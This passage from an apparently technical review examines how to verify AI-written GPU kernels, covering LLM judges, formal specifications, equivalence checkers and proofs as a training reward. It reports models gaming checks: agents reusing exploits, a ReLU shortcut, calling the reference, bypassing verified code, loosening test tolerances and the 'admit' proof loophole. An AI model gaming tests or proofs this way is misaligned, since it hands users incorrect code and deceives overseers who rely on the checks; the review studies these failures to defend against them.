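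Fixed rules can be combined with an LLM judge. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulations on GPUs, uses fixed rules to check explicit restrictions, such as which parts of the interface an agent may change. It uses Claude Opus 5 to judge issues that depend on context, such as how one computation depends on another. A run passes only if every check returns a favourable verdict, so a run with a missing verdict fails.

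Early detection helps even if a judge is imperfect. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) reports that once an agent has cheated, its later attempts tend to reuse the exploit. The paper's judge receives the kernel, the reference and an estimate of the fastest possible time, and labels each attempt as clean, a minor problem or gaming.

Liu and colleagues argue that model judges are imprecise, and they prefer checks that run the program. The evidence supports them on numerical errors, where Lange and colleagues' verifiers were right only 73 percent of the time. False comments in a program may also mislead judges. For example, a comment in one of that study's kernels wrongly describes the kernel as writing only inside the array. Removing comments before the review would prevent that mistake.

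For kernels, the two approaches can support each other because comparison with the reference can confirm or refute many of the judge's objections. When a judge flags a calculation as possibly wrong, it can propose a valid input on which the kernel should fail, so a false alarm requires only one extra test. This doesn't catch errors that the judge misses, and training would still reward them. Developers who use a judge in training should therefore have people or a different model audit a sample of the kernels it accepts.

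## Formal proof as a check on tests

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, and a reader can overlook a wrong index. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range. It starts from a formal specification, which has two parts: a precondition that defines the valid inputs and a postcondition that the output must satisfy. For the students' median program, the precondition could allow any three whole numbers, and the postcondition could be:

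- the result is one of the three inputs;
- at least two inputs are no larger than the result, and at least two are no smaller.

This defines the median without describing how to compute it. In a machine-checked proof, a program checks every step of the argument that the code meets the specification.

### Repaired programs and their specifications

In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) wrote specifications for the six student assignments that Smith and colleagues had used. They ran four repair tools on the faulty programs and checked the resulting patches with Pex, which searches for inputs that make a program violate its specification.

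Pex works much like KLEE, but it explores the patched program instead of the instructor's correct solution. In GenProg's bad median patch, one path returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Pex searches for inputs that take this path and violate the postcondition. One solution is 6, 2 and 8, for which the patch returns 8 instead of the median, 6.

| Tool | Faulty programs | Patches that passed the tests | Patches with no violation found | Share wrong |
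|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 570 | 127 | 30 | 76% |
| Angelix | 359 | 89 | 23 | 74% |
| Nopol | 297 | 32 | 6 | 81% |

The fourth tool, AutoFix, produced a single patch, which was wrong. Pex explores a limited number of paths, so it may have missed other wrong patches. False alarms are unlikely, because the researchers ran each of Pex's inputs on the original patched program to confirm the failure.

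Le and colleagues had found almost the same rate for Angelix, 75 percent, with held-out tests. But this time the tools had more tests to work with, 13 to 18 per assignment, apparently the instructor's and KLEE's suites combined. If so, every patch in the table would have passed both suites from the earlier experiments.

Zemín and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same patches. They took 2,120 distinct Angelix patches from the files that Le and colleagues had released, and 422 of them passed the assignments' tests. Pex found violations in 342 of those, or 81 percent. The rate varied a lot between assignments. Pex found no violations in only 11 of 283 patches for the smallest of four numbers, compared with 66 of 130 for the median. The overall rate is rough because the researchers could not fully match the files to the published experiments, but passing the tests was clearly weak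 evidence that a patch was correct.

Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, ran seven repair tools on Java programs with formal specifications and checked the patches with an automatic verifier. About 59 percent of the patches were correct and about 41 percent overfitted. Held-out tests on Defects4J had given higher overfitting rates, between 54 and 86 percent for four tools. However, the tools and programs differ, and each of Nilizadeh's programs contained exactly one bug, which probably made them easier to repair. The lower rate therefore doesn't indicate that held-out tests are too strict.

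Adding tests to a small suite, like using a specification, can reduce overfitting. Zemín and colleagues also gave the tools about 100 extra tests per assignment, mostly covering every combination of small inputs. For the assignment to find the median of three numbers, these were all 125 triples of integers from −2 to 2. With the extra tests, Angelix produced 36 patches, 33 of them correct, compared with 23 correct out of 89 before. With about 1,000 extra tests, it often ran out of time, and the number of correct patches fell to 16.

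The corresponding results for GenProg look unreliable. The number of patches it produced rose from 127 to 256 with the extra tests, and only 10 were correct. The paper attributes this to randomness, but any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, an earlier version of the study, GenProg timed out on every program with the larger suites.

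Most software has no formal specification, and because of the cost, Zemín and colleagues don't propose writing one for every industrial repair. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) reports that specifications helped language models write better tests, but that JML, a specification language for Java, was not expressive enough for some industrial code. Kernels are easier to specify because they come with a reference implementation.

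### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same output for all inputs. One way is to run both on symbols and compare the resulting formulas. Such a checker should reject Kimi K2.6's hinge loss kernel, even though the kernel's error on random inputs was far below the tolerance. For the prediction in row 1 and column 2, the reference computes max(0, 1 − p₁₂ × t₂), while the kernel computes max(0, 1 − p₁₂ × t₁).

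Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It handles convolutions, matrix multiplications and several forms of attention. Volta is sound, meaning it never declares two kernels equivalent when they are not. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, meaning it always recognises equivalent ones. The undecidability argument rules out a sound and complete checker for all programs, but not for a restricted class. The method Biberstein and colleagues used on Sakana's archive is also an equivalence checker, and like Volta it ignores rounding.

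### A hundred verified kernels

Martínez and Sorensen ask agents to write the proof along with the kernel. They support this partly with a faulty softmax kernel that KernelBench accepts. Threads in such a kernel typically share intermediate results through a small, fast memory, and a barrier makes each thread wait until the others have finished writing. The faulty kernel lacks one barrier, apparently because the researchers removed it to test the benchmark, so a thread may read a value too early, depending on timing. Nvidia's race detector flags the kernel, but it checks only this shared memory and also reported races in Nvidia's own fast matrix multiplications.

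The verified kernels are written in Kuiper, a framework built on F\*, a language that can check mathematical statements about code. Kuiper prevents races by tracking permissions. In a simple matrix multiplication, every thread may read both input matrices, but each owns only one cell of the output. The verifier checks that no two threads own the same cell.

To prove that the cell receives the right value, the agent supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The invariant here is that the running sum equals the total of the products added so far. This holds at the start, when the sum is zero, and each pass preserves it, so after the last pass the sum is the complete value of the cell. The argument works for matrices of any size. Once the verifier accepts the program, Kuiper translates it into CUDA.

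Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Martínez and Sorensen produced kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The agents wrote each kernel and ran the benchmark's tests before writing the specification and proof. They wrote nearly all the code, but one of the researchers planned the work and reviewed each kernel, partly to check that its specification was strong enough. The agents reused existing specifications where they could, which reduced the reviewing. Most of the work was building shared components, whose design people guided. Once these existed, a task took about 60 to 150 lines.

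Martínez and Sorensen describe the kernels as not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA and give no speedup figures. Proofs don't have to make a kernel slow, though, since Kuiper's developers had already verified matrix multiplications that ran as fast as hand-written versions.

A bug in F\* or its solver, the translation into CUDA, Nvidia's compiler or the model of the hardware could invalidate the guarantee. Short pieces of unverified code also connect the kernels to PyTorch, and the verifier currently accepts a few technical statements about permissions without proof. "Verified" therefore slightly overstates the result, but all the kernels share the remaining assumptions, so experts can examine them once.

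### Real numbers or floating-point numbers

Most of the Kuiper proofs treat the computer's numbers as approximations of real numbers and ignore rounding. The paper reports 14 tasks with exact floating-point specifications in its text but marks 22 in its appendix. For the rest, the proof shows that the algebra is right but does not bound the numerical error.

This avoids rejecting correct kernels for adding numbers in a different order. Martínez and Sorensen wrote a textbook matrix-vector multiplication that failed KernelBench's test with an error of 53.5. A version that compensates for rounding reduced the error to about 0.03, and both versions satisfy the same specification. Each output sums about a million products, so if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do in KernelBench, each output is around 260,000 and the error of 53.5 is only about 0.02 percent. Martínez and Sorensen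 describe the outputs as being around 1, which would make the relative error enormous.

A proof that ignores rounding can also miss serious faults. The variance formula in GPT-5.5's normalisation kernel is correct for real numbers, so such a proof could accept the kernel despite its large rounding errors.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) instead prove statements about single-precision numbers. A fixed program translates both the PyTorch reference and the generated CUDA code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A separate tool, VerCors, checks for races and memory errors. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels that passed both checks for 22 of the 30 KernelBench problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 11. Opus 5 proved the calculation correct for all 30, but VerCors confirmed safety for only 23.

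These proofs catch differences that don't exist in real-number arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic distinguishes 0 from −0, and one of Opus 5's ReLU kernels returned −0 where the specification requires 0. Another model's softmax kernel used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference's maximum passes it on. Few users would care about the sign of zero, but ignoring a NaN can hide a training failure.

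Exponentials are harder, because different libraries round them differently. Browne and colleagues therefore leave the function undefined and prove that the kernel applies it to the same number as the reference. The result holds only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function.

Exact equality also makes the order of addition part of the specification. A kernel that sums in a faster order can then fail even if it is more accurate. PyTorch doesn't guarantee a particular order for its matrix multiplication, so a kernel that exactly matches the Lean specification may still differ slightly from PyTorch's output. For such kernels, a bound on the error, like the one numoracle calculates for each output, would be more useful than exact equality or no limit.

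### Proofs for existing kernels

Agents can also verify code that was written without a proof in mind. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) translates low-level GPU code into Lean using fixed rules. It first checks that no two threads can interfere with each other. An agent then divides the program into segments and proves that they compute the same result as PyTorch in real arithmetic. LARK builds the theorem from fixed definitions and the task's description, so the agent doesn't write it.

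The open model GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels, and Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five that combine several operations. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a fault, and in most of them it identified a race or a wrong calculation. Rejection alone would prove little, since LARK rejects anything it can't verify, including correct kernels.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took ten kernels from published libraries and made small changes so that LARK could process them. It verified nine. In the tenth, a softmax kernel, one thread reads a cell while another is writing to it. The program discards the value it reads, so the output is still right and random tests would not reveal the race. The paper calls this a bug, which makes it sound more serious than it is.

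The published results use different tasks and prove different things:

| System | What it verifies | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Generated CUDA | Mostly integers or real numbers | 14% of KernelBench's single operations |
| Kuiper | Kernels written with their proofs | Real numbers for most tasks | All 100 single operations, with small gaps |
| LARK | Existing low-level code | Real numbers | 10 of 12 single operations (GLM 5.3) |
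| Browne and colleagues | Generated CUDA | Single precision | 22 of 30 problems (Claude Opus 5) |

ProofWright is an earlier system in which agents annotate CUDA code and write proofs. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it proved memory safety and the absence of races for 74 percent of the tasks, but could prove equivalence for far fewer.

### Proof as a reward

A training run could give a kernel its speed reward only if a verifier accepts a proof that the kernel is correct. A kernel could then no longer earn the reward by passing the tests while violating the specification. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut could not earn it, because no valid proof could show that returning a negative number unchanged is correct. Nor could a kernel that gives a wrong output on only one secret input, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

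A shortcut could still pass formal proof if the specification is flawed. An agent that writes its own specification could reasonably copy the task's input range into the precondition, which would make the shortcut provably correct. A contradictory precondition is worse, because it allows no inputs and so every kernel meets the specification. LARK guards against contradictory preconditions by proving that valid inputs exist.

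A weak postcondition creates a different incentive, to sacrifice precision for speed. LARK's proofs ignore rounding, so a less precise kernel can receive the same certificate as a more precise one. If the less precise kernel is faster, a speed reward would favour it. The reward therefore still has to include a numerical test, as it does in LARK's procedure.

If the specifications were set before training, the model couldn't weaken them, but someone would still have to check that they describe the intended computation. If a specification for the hinge loss used the row's target where PyTorch uses the column's, Kimi K2.6's wrong kernel would pass. In LARK, an agent writes the formal version of the PyTorch program. The developers test this version beforehand, but no proof shows that it matches the original. Checking a specification is worthwhile for a benchmark because thousands of attempts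 can use it, whereas a repair tool usually needs a new specification for each program.

A model can also attack the verification process. F\* has a command, admit, that accepts a statement without proof, so Martínez and Sorensen scan every program for it. They also had to explicitly forbid other shortcuts. Some of their agents wrote programs that called the PyTorch reference, and others bypassed the verified kernel or wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. A reward would need to confirm that the verified code is the code that runs. It would also need a reliable timer, since a proof of correctness doesn't measure speed.

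The time and computation that formal proof requires may be the largest obstacle to using it. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each PTX kernel that it verified with LARK. At that rate, verifying sixteen attempts at one task, the number used to train Kevin, would take about 5 billion tokens. Browne and colleagues needed only five or six minutes per round on simpler kernels, including the time to write them, so the amount required depends heavily on the kernel and the method.

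Proofs can also fail for correct kernels. Browne and colleagues' system rejected a version of ReLU that agreed with the reference on every input, because the prover could not connect its form to the specification. If unproved kernels get no reward, training favours code that is easy to verify, and that code may be slow.

One compromise would be to give 0.3 for passing the tests, as Kevin's reward did, and add the speedup only after a proof. In a group with one ReLU shortcut, four proved kernels as fast as PyTorch and three failures, the shortcut would get 0.3 and each proved kernel 1.3. The shortcut's reward would be below the group average of 0.69, so training would make it less likely despite its apparent speed.
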